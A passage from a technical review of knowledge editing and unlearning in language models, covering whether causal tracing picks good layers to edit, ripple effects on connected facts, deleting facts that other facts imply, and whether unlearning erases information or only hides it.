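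So an edit doesn't have to be shared across the whole range of layers that MEMIT changes. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) had already pointed out that spreading an edit across layers is separate from the rest of the method and that MEMIT can also edit a single layer. Li and colleagues changed only the first and last layers of the range, giving each its own correction, and improved four editing methods by an average of 35.6%.

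Wang and Veitch found that truthfulness can also be edited in several places. They tried 24 randomly chosen attention heads one at a time, and five could each make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. None of the five stood out in a probe. The 16 heads that a probe did choose produced much better answers than random heads, but only until the researchers optimised the interventions, so location can seem to matter when it doesn't.

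Recall may also need several transformations in sequence, and Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any of them. This could explain why edits work across the early and middle layers. It is a weaker explanation for why they work at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, since the minimal paths in other models ended much earlier. Overriding is a more natural explanation there. Edits could do both, altering a needed step in lower layers and overriding the result in higher ones.

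Some of the mismatch may come from the traces themselves. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only two examples, but a measurement this unstable can't correlate strongly with anything, and it would be a poor guide to editing even if the thing it measures matters.

### What tracing still gets right

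Hase and colleagues still see value in tracing because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They treat tracing and editing as answers to different questions, which matches the distinction between causal and editable localisation.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* reports a closer link, finding that edits were better and more specific at layers and words with larger tracing effects. But in the audio part of the model, tracing identified the same layers, 27 to 29, for both the first and last word of the subject, so the advantage there came from choosing the right word. This supports using tracing to choose a token position, which Hase and colleagues accept, more than using it to choose a layer.

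*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared layers' tracing scores with edit success in two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation. The study again compared averages for groups of layers, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that an individual fact's trace is useful for choosing where to edit it.

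The type of component also matters. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports accurate edits across many layers in both attention and MLP components, but edits to MLP layers were more successful overall and carried over better to related questions. This supports focusing on MLP layers but doesn't show which one to edit.

### Are traced layers still the right default?

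Tracing remains common. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted way to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026), a new editing method, uses it to pick a block of neighbouring layers separately for each of six models. The layer where the tracing effect peaks can change with further training. In Qwen3, it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a layer choice copied from the base model could miss it.

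Other developers have moved away from it. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer whose neurons respond most strongly to the new fact, along with the layers on either side. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and notes that the layers they change need not be the ones that retrieve the fact.

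The most direct test comes from Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used a stabilised version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. Results with the golden layer were usually within two or three percentage points of results with the best layer for each fact. On one set of Llama 2 edits, for example, accuracy was 96.7% with the golden layer and 96.9% with the best layer for each fact.

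This fits the regression results of Hase and colleagues. Choosing a good layer matters, but the same layer suits most facts, so locating each fact adds little. Golden layers also carried over well between datasets but differed between models. They seem to depend more on how a model passes information along than on where it stores a given fact.

The traced layer wasn't always close to the best. On a set of biographical texts, the golden layer in GPT-2 XL reached 82.6% accuracy and the traced layer 68.9%. Datta and colleagues propose a cheaper way to find a good layer, which gives each layer L the score

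score(L) = Σ g_L(old answer) · g_L(new answer)

where g_L is the gradient of the model's error on that answer with respect to the layer's parameters, and the sum runs over a sample of planned edits. A high score means that changes to the layer would strongly affect both answers. In GPT-2 XL, this beat tracing by an average of only 1.9% on an overall score across three editing methods. The gain was larger in some cases, with up to 19.2% higher accuracy in Gemma 3. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random, so it isn't worthless as a rough guide.

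Results for a model that handles both images and text are also mixed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing traced layers with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. The two scored within half a point of each other on the main measures. Editing traced layers scored higher on a stricter test of whether edits generalise (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on a stricter test of whether they leave other knowledge alone (17.4 against 19.8). Choosing layers separately for each input raised the generalisation score to 76.3, so selecting layers fact by fact may still help some editing methods slightly, even if causal tracing is a poor way to do it.

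Tracing can also be slow, which is another reason not to use it by default. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, it sometimes took about as long as trying edits at every layer, while their gradient score was at least 30 times faster. They could also find a near-optimal layer by trying edits on a tenth of a dataset. A developer with enough compute to trace a model often has enough to try edits on a sample this way, which measures edit success directly.

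## What happens to connected facts when one is changed or removed?

After an edit, a model can answer every question about the edited fact correctly and still give answers that contradict one another. Suppose a model gives Lionel Messi's team as Paris Saint-Germain, and an engineer changes it to Inter Miami. The model should then also give a different league and country of residence, but the same nationality. The other facts that should change are the edit's ripple effect.

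Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define this on a graph. They treat a model's knowledge as a set K of triplets and write an edit as

(e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

where o* is the new object. The ripple effect is the set of triplets that K must gain, lose or change to describe the world after the edit. Its size is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because the Colosseum would change country and the Romans would probably change language. Giving a musician another sibling is much milder.

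### The RippleEdits benchmark

To measure ripple effects, Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits from facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Its three subsets contain 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. All the questions concern facts within two links of the edit. One edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
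|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has the new sibling | Yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
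| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person | No |

They tested ROME, MEMIT and an older editing method on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalisation was much lower for well-known subjects, which have more connected facts. With ROME on GPT-J, it fell from 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects to 5.5% for popular ones.

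In most failures, the edit changed the model's answer about a connected fact without correcting it. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models, and the model kept its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or produced text such as "unknown".

The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, which left the parameters alone and put the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that". In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain most of ROME's failures.

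### Results in 2026

Editing methods have improved since then, but they still change many facts they should leave alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. But 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

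In their main comparison, they gave every method the related facts along with the requested edit, which makes the task easier than in 2023. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 43% to 63% on three measures of wanted changes, and 41% and 56% on two measures of preservation. Their own method, which plans the changes to a group of related facts together, scored 58% to 73% on wanted changes and 64% to 72% on preservation. It rejected about 4% of the edits as too risky, and its success rate on the edited facts themselves was 96.2%, compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit.

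Damage can also extend beyond the two links that RippleEdits covers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that correct answers turned wrong at every distance tested, from one to five links away from the updated fact. These distant errors were more persistent in larger models. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored higher on RippleEdits in larger models, but the two results are compatible because a model can get more of the nearby consequences right and still show more damage further away.

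### Predicting which facts will move

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict whether a change carries over from one fact to another. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of the two facts:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q_x and a_x are a question and answer about fact x, and q_y and a_y are their counterparts for fact y. Each gradient has one slope per parameter. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a hypothetical model with two parameters, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

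Calculus gives a reason to expect this to work. If training moves the parameters a small distance η along the gradient of x, the probability of y changes by about

η × ∇P(x) · ∇P(y)

so facts with similar gradients should rise and fall together. ROME and MEMIT don't make small steps along a gradient, so for them the argument is only approximate. Even so, when the researchers tested both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the correlation between GradSim and success on connected facts reached 0.85.

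The results fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A large gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each cluster. GradSim also had no significant correlation with changes to facts that should have stayed the same, so an engineer could not rely on it to predict that kind of damage. The researchers say they have shown correlation, not causation.

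After language models were edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, so a change to one carried over to the other even though they contradict each other. When asked what language he speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria" again instead of "Arabic". An edit to a fact in English or Chinese should carry over completely to the other language, but gradient similarity (GradSim) between the two was close to zero and edits transferred poorly.

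*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer predictor that compares facts by their activations in a single middle layer. Activations take less computation than gradients. Across 11,427 facts, the measure's correlation with unintended changes was on average 62.2% higher than that of earlier predictors. This is a relative improvement, so the correlation itself could still be modest.

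### When closeness helps and when it harms

Huang and colleagues grouped edits by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of connected facts in the layer that the editing method changes. They call this closeness key-space coupling.

Among facts that should change, moderate closeness went with more success, but very close keys could lower it. The equations of an edit suggest why. Suppose two facts have keys k₁ and k₂ and need new values v₁ and v₂. The edited matrix W′ must satisfy W′k₁ = v₁ and W′k₂ = v₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

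W′(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂

If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 5 apart, W′ has to magnify the difference by a factor of fifty. It will then also magnify small differences between other keys. Close keys therefore help when connected facts need similar values, but cause trouble when the facts need different ones, such as a league and a country.

For facts that should stay the same, closeness was associated only with more damage. Density was the clearest warning sign. When the keys of these facts were packed closely together, edits damaged more of them, with no comparable gain elsewhere. These are correlations across existing facts, since the researchers did not move keys together or apart to test the effect.

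Some of this is hard to avoid because, as with Beats Music, the vector at Messi's name doesn't depend on the words that follow it. An edit that responds to that vector can therefore affect answers about both his team and his mother.

### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Editing a fact should also update the facts that follow from it, but a deletion also has to cover the facts from which someone could infer the deleted one.

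Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared editing and unlearning on 13 models and concluded that editing tends to change too many related facts and unlearning too few. When they classified failures in open-ended answers, they found unwanted spreading in 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and incomplete forgetting in 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. However, accuracy on their four-option questions about the updated facts was often between 16% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Changes this weak make it hard to measure how far they spread.

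*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes superficial from deep unlearning. Unlearning is superficial if the model no longer gives the target fact but retains other facts that imply it. It is deep if no set of retained facts implies the target. Minimal deep unlearning also keeps as many other facts as possible.

The Weasley family from the Harry Potter books provides a small example. The target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and two paths support it, one through their father, Arthur, and one through their mother, Molly. The numbers are invented and represent the model's confidence in each fact:

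- Arthur is Ron's father (0.95), and Arthur is Ginny's father (0.80).
- Molly is Ron's mother (0.90), and Molly is Ginny's mother (0.70).

Deleting the sibling fact alone leaves both paths intact. Since each path needs both of its links, removing one link from each is enough. There are four ways to do this, and adding up the confidence of the removed links gives a rough measure of the knowledge lost:

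| Links removed | Cost | If the model also knows that Arthur and Molly are married |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur–Ginny and Molly–Ginny | 1.50 | The target stays hidden |
| Arthur–Ron and Molly–Ginny | 1.65 | Ron's mother is married to Ginny's father |
| Arthur–Ginny and Molly–Ron | 1.70 | Ron's father is married to Ginny's mother |
| Arthur–Ron and Molly–Ron | 1.85 | The target stays hidden |

The smallest cut removes both of Ginny's links to her parents. It works, but it also deletes the information about who her parents are, which nobody asked to remove. The two middle cuts block the original paths but fail once the marriage creates another, so someone who overlooked the marriage could easily choose a cut that doesn't work.

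Real inferences can be more complicated than these. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six kinds of inference that lead to a deleted fact, including chaining facts together, applying general rules to particular cases, and reasoning backwards from an outcome that did not happen.

### How much survives in related facts

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how often related facts give a deleted one away. They chose 200 target facts known to each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from a public knowledge graph. After applying one of five unlearning methods, they asked the model about other facts that might connect the target's subject to its object in up to three links. They kept the facts that the model still affirmed with enough confidence. A second language model, acting as a judge, then rated from 0 to 5 how well these facts supported the target.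 The score for unlearning is

effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

In most settings, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge had the related facts than when it had only the target. For one method on Qwen, it fell from 0.702 to 0.534. Some of the larger percentage drops mean little because the unlearning had hardly worked even when judged on the target alone. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop.

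One of their examples is the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was unsure of this, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and that company to Brookfield Place as its owner. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two links. The inference is plausible but not certain, since an owner can employ several architects.

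The judge did the reasoning instead of the unlearned model, so the study measures what a capable person could reconstruct by questioning the model. This is the right test for private or dangerous information, but it doesn't show that the model would make the inference itself. On a sample of 50 targets, the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of human raters, although both sometimes missed paths.

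### Searching for paths and cutting them

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turned the idea of cutting paths into an unlearning method called DUMIC. It has three stages:

1. Search for paths by asking the model about the target's subject, then about the entities in its answers, and so on towards the object. The Jacobian lens adds entities that are active inside the model but missing from its answers.
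2. Discard paths that don't support the target or that contain facts the model doesn't know.
3. Find the cheapest set of links that breaks every remaining path, using the model's confidence as the cost, and unlearn those facts together with the target.

In Gemma 4 31B, the lens raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376, and the share of targets with at least one such path from 76% to 93%. This is a practical use for information about a model's internals, though the lens helps find facts to delete, not the parameters that hold them.

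Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on the 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with the most supporting paths in each of two models. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus the cut, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search found. The table gives the results for one of their five training methods, which lowers the probability of the forget set while training the model to keep other facts. The path score is 1 if every supporting path is broken, and "nearby" is the share of answers about other facts in the neighbourhood that stayed the same.

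| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: paths | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby | Gemma 4 31B: paths | Gemma 4 31B: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Deleting all the supporting facts broke nearly every path, but in Gemma it also changed about 80% of the nearby answers. The cut avoided most of this damage but left many of Gemma's paths open. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed in either model, so a developer who checked only such a test would have missed the damage to nearby answers.

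Part of the improvement comes from unlearning more examples. For Qwen, the targets-only set had 100 examples and the set with the cut had 236. Enlarging the targets-only set to 236 raised its path score from 0.555 to 0.716, so about half of the gain in the table remains when both sets are the same size. For the other four training methods, the remaining advantage was smaller (0.033 to 0.065), and the cut always did more damage to nearby facts.

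The path score also favors the method because it measures what the method was designed to do. A path counts as broken if the model gets one of the path's facts wrong, and no judge tries to reconstruct the target. By this measure, training on the targets alone broke more than half of Qwen's paths. Some targets may lie on each other's paths, but some of the broken paths probably count as successes only because training damaged facts that nobody meant to delete.

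### Neighbours that should survive

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests forgetting and preservation together. For each deleted fact, it includes direct questions, rewordings, inverse questions, and questions that need two or three facts to answer. It also tests whether other facts about the same subject survive. For example, a model made to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should still know where he was born. The retained facts must have objects more than three links from the deleted object, so that they don't give the deleted fact away.

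On Llama 3 8B, an existing unlearning method called NPO scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions, where 1 means that nothing of the right answer remains. It scored only 0.209 on inverse questions, not far above the model's score of 0.096 before unlearning, so the facts were still largely available when asked about in the other direction.

Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, lowers the probability of the target while training the model to keep its answers to about ten closely related questions. It scored 1.000 on direct questions, 0.725 on inverse questions and 1.000 on questions that needed several facts. The score for retained facts fell from 0.728 before unlearning to 0.698. This small drop may not mean there was little damage, because the score compares wording as well as content. The same score rose to 0.938 after NPO, though unlearning is unlikely to have added so many new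 facts.

The benchmark's rule for choosing retained facts also excludes the hardest cases, those close to the target. On an older benchmark that includes them, NEDS reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts from 90.7% to 57.7%. Training in that test protected general abilities instead of related facts. NPO kept accuracy on neighbouring facts at 86.7% but removed much less of the target knowledge.

### Why well-connected facts cost more to delete

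These two goals conflict partly because of the graph's structure. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of links whose removal separates two nodes equals the largest number of paths between them that share no link. Ron and Ginny have two such paths, so hiding their relationship requires removing at least two facts. A target with twenty such paths needs at least twenty deletions, and each removes a true fact that may be useful. Better unlearning methods can reduce accidental damage but can't lower this minimum number of deletions.

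Wei and colleagues found the same conflict. When a model kept more than 80% of its answers about nearby facts, it also tended to keep most of the support for the target. The problem also grows with the number of targets. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, DUMIC's average path score fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.729 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the paths.

A developer can accept a weaker standard, such as hiding a fact only from people who don't already know the related facts. If the related facts are public, deleting them from the model too gives little protection, since a person can look them up and infer the hidden fact without the model.

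### Graph-like storage or related answers?

The removal experiments are not evidence that a model stores its facts as a graph. The paths that Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found are logical relations among a model's answers, and they would exist however the model stored the facts. Someone could write the Weasley facts on separate cards, throw away the one about Ron and Ginny, and still infer the relationship from the rest, even though nothing links the cards.

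Ripple effects are more revealing, because a real knowledge graph would pass some of the tests automatically, though not all. Messi's team and his country of residence are separate links, so changing one leaves the other unchanged. But once Prince is linked to a new sibling, a program that follows links from Paisley Park Records through its founder will find that sibling without any further change. GPT-2 XL answered only 38% of such questions correctly after ROME edits. One likely reason is that the edit responds to Prince's name in a particular layer, while a question that mentions only his record label may lead the model to retrieve Prince after that layer or not at all. The poor results on inverse questions in GONE are also evidence against the idea that a fact is stored as a single link that works in both directions.

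GradSim provides evidence that facts overlap in a model's parameters, but the overlap doesn't follow the links of a knowledge graph. A statement and its negation are close together, while the same fact in English and Chinese can be far apart. Dahal and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the activations. Their retained facts were all more than three links from the deleted ones, yet those with the most similar representations had an average answer probability of 0.75 after unlearning, compared with 0.85 for the least similar, though some of that gap may have existed before unlearning. A graph of a model's answers can help a developer find the facts that would reveal a deleted one, but it is a poor guide to which other facts the deletion will damage.

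## Does locating knowledge help to remove it for good?

Developers usually judge a deletion by the model's answers, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the update erased the fact from the parameters or only stopped the model from giving it. The difference matters most when people can download the parameters and train the model further.

Location might therefore matter more for unlearning than for editing. An edit can succeed in almost any layer because it only has to outweigh the old answer. Erasing a fact by updating layers that don't hold it should be harder, because the parameters that do hold it have to change.

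### Hiding and erasing

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a model had learned that year. A method that really erases the answer should produce the same parameters in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

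I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ stands for the trained parameters and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Many unlearning methods aim only to suppress knowledge. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from methods intended to remove it, such as gradient ascent. Methods intended to suppress knowledge include training a model to refuse or to give wrong answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that privacy law may require removal, whereas keeping harmful content out of a model's answers may need only suppression. They also cite growing evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge often just suppress it.

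Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. This is an early sign that locating knowledge could help remove it, at least for concepts that have such a vector.

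### A test for hidden facts

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a practical test. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. If its accuracy on the others recovers, the model must still have had the information after unlearning, because the retraining facts couldn't have supplied it.

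They tested Llama 3 8B on years of twentieth-century events, on general-knowledge questions and on questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One unlearning method was gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on text related to the forget set. The third trained the model on wrong answers. The main results cover only versions that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the retained material. The measure was

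recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after retraining)

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one test with RMU, accuracy fell to 25% on material the model was meant to keep, yet retraining still brought back most of the years.

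Facts learned more recently behaved differently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of made-up people and then tried to remove that knowledge. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. The questions were multiple choice, and a model that had never seen these people still reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% could mean that almost nothing was left. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. This is a problem for research on location, because researchers can be sure where a fact is stored only if they put it there themselves.

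A low recovery rate doesn't prove erasure either. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test, because retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming.

Deeb and Roger designed one experiment to check their test, but it also bears directly on location. They taught a model the made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on the ones to be kept. But the layers trained on the birthdays had not changed, and retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%. An update in the wrong place can therefore hide facts quite selectively without erasing them.

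### Updating the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, make the strongest case for choosing where in a model to apply unlearning updates. They build on an account of recall in which early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and later components extract the answer. An update that disables only the extraction leaves the fact available to any other component that can read it, so they update only the lookup layers. They argue that methods such as causal tracing, which rank components by their effect on the output, tend to pick out the extraction components instead.

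They compared these choices in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, using two sets of facts. The first was the list of athletes and their sports from Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding*. To find the lookup layers for these facts, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. The second set came from CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for such a probe. For these facts, they first found the components that contribute directly to the answer, then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

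Most of the experiments replaced an answer instead of deleting it. For example, Guo and colleagues trained a model to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping its answers for the others. They compared updating the lookup layers with updating the parts chosen by causal tracing, random parts of the same size, all MLP layers, and the whole model.

Several tests checked for the old answer. On multiple-choice questions, a format the edits had not used, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport far more often than models edited with the other localisation methods, a difference of more than 40%. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and rewordings. Guo and colleagues then applied Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the models on half of the edited athletes and testing them on the rest. This recovered up to 63% of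 the lost information after edits to traced components, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

Probes showed a similar difference. After edits to traced components, a probe on the early layers could still recover almost every athlete's original sport, but it recovered much less after edits to the lookup layers. This result is less independent than the others because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers for the athletes. Editing the layers where a probe first finds the sport is likely to do well on a test that also uses a probe.

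The retraining result also comes from a single task. When Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half of the players taught the model the answer for the other half, so the facts weren't independent. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing, wherever they had made the edit. The athlete task had only three sports to choose from, so some of the recovery may have been guessing. But guessing should help all the edited models about equally, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between 20% and 63%.

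These findings conflict less with the editing results of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and they found that updating the traced components often worked no better than updating the whole model. They also used the same lookup layers for every athlete in a given model. Their method identifies where a model handles a kind of fact, which is easier than finding where it stores the fact about one person.

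### Random regions do as well

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether locating knowledge at a finer scale, in the value vectors of individual MLP neurons, helps to remove it. They found no benefit when they tried to remove 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors, from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B.

Lee and colleagues began with three published ways of choosing parameters for unlearning. The first picks the value vectors that contribute most when the model produces the answers, and the other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients. They used each method to select 10% of the vectors, then updated only those. For comparison, they did the same with a random 10%.

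Removing more of the forget set usually means losing more of the retain set, so a comparison at one arbitrary strength of unlearning can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore measured both at many strengths and plotted one against the other. Their main measure is the area under that curve, where higher is better. It is based on extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer that a model can complete when given the beginning.

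| Vectors updated | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Most active | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection also did best on a second measure, how much a model has forgotten when its general performance has dropped to 95% of its original level. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MemFlex and WAGLE, which were designed to select other units. But when Lee and colleagues used WAGLE's original procedure, which ranks individual parameters, it still did slightly worse than random selection.

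These methods might simply be bad at finding the right vectors. To find out, Lee and colleagues created a situation in which they knew the answer:

1. They trained the whole model on the retain set only.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, which planted the facts there.
3. They unlearned the facts by updating either the planted region or a different random 10%, then compared the results.

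They ran this with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, which gives 16 comparisons. The planted region did better in nine of them and the other region in seven, about what chance would produce. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31.

These methods train on the model's outputs or activations instead of specifying new values for the vectors, so the training target might have been too indirect to benefit from the true location. To test this, Lee and colleagues also trained the updated region to make every MLP layer's output match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the other region achieved this about as well as training the planted one. They conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on a particular set of parameters, because a model can reach the same behaviour in several ways.

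The design supports that conclusion about behaviour, but not one about erasure. When Lee and colleagues updated the other region, they left the planted vectors exactly as training on the forget set had made them, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the information must still have been in the parameters. The experiment with the two halves of a model shows that answers can disappear while the information remains, since retraining brought the answers back. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their unlearned models, so their results don't show whether the choice of region affects how long the facts stay gone.

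### Planting personal data in known parameters

In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia built an earlier benchmark in which the location of the knowledge was known. They fine-tuned only selected neurons in each layer on certain passages, so that those neurons had to store the passages, then checked whether localisation methods could find them. A companion benchmark used passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could identify neurons that contributed to the model's memory of a passage, but removing those neurons often damaged its memory of other passages too. Chang and colleagues did not use the known-location benchmark to test unlearning methods.

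Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) do test them on a larger scale in *LACUNA*. They continued training two open OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible parameters, with no overlap. Text about a person could change only the parameters of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any parameter. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

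Boglioni and colleagues then measured how precisely each unlearning method changed the planted parameters. They scored every parameter, for example by how much the method had changed it or had reversed the change made in planting. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen parameter from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside them. A method that ignored location would get 0.5. For each method, they reported the best result from the different ways of scoring.

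They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that can update the whole model. They also tested an "oracle" that was given the true location and applied gradient difference only there. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns show the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model still produced.

| Method | Data to forget | Data to keep | Precision |
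|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

The oracle's high precision only confirms that the measure works, because the oracle couldn't change anything outside the planted parameters. The low scores are more informative, because they show that good answers after an update are weak evidence that it changed the right parameters. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the model's answers while hardly favouring the parameters that had stored them. In the larger model, MemFlex matched the oracle in both middle columns with a precision of only 0.500.

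To test whether the data was gone, Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's personal data and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details exposed. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left a large share of email addresses recoverable, SimNPO left less, and the oracle left the least. This result, which Lee and colleagues' experiment could not provide, supports the view that locating knowledge helps to remove it.

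This pattern did not hold for every kind of data. For numerical fields, such as phone numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle despite its precision of about 0.515. With MemFlex, the larger model exposed no phone numbers. That model leaked much less in general, which Boglioni and colleagues say may be because the attack was weak at that size. Where SimNPO and the oracle both leaked data, they often exposed the same people, so some of the data may be hard to remove by any method.

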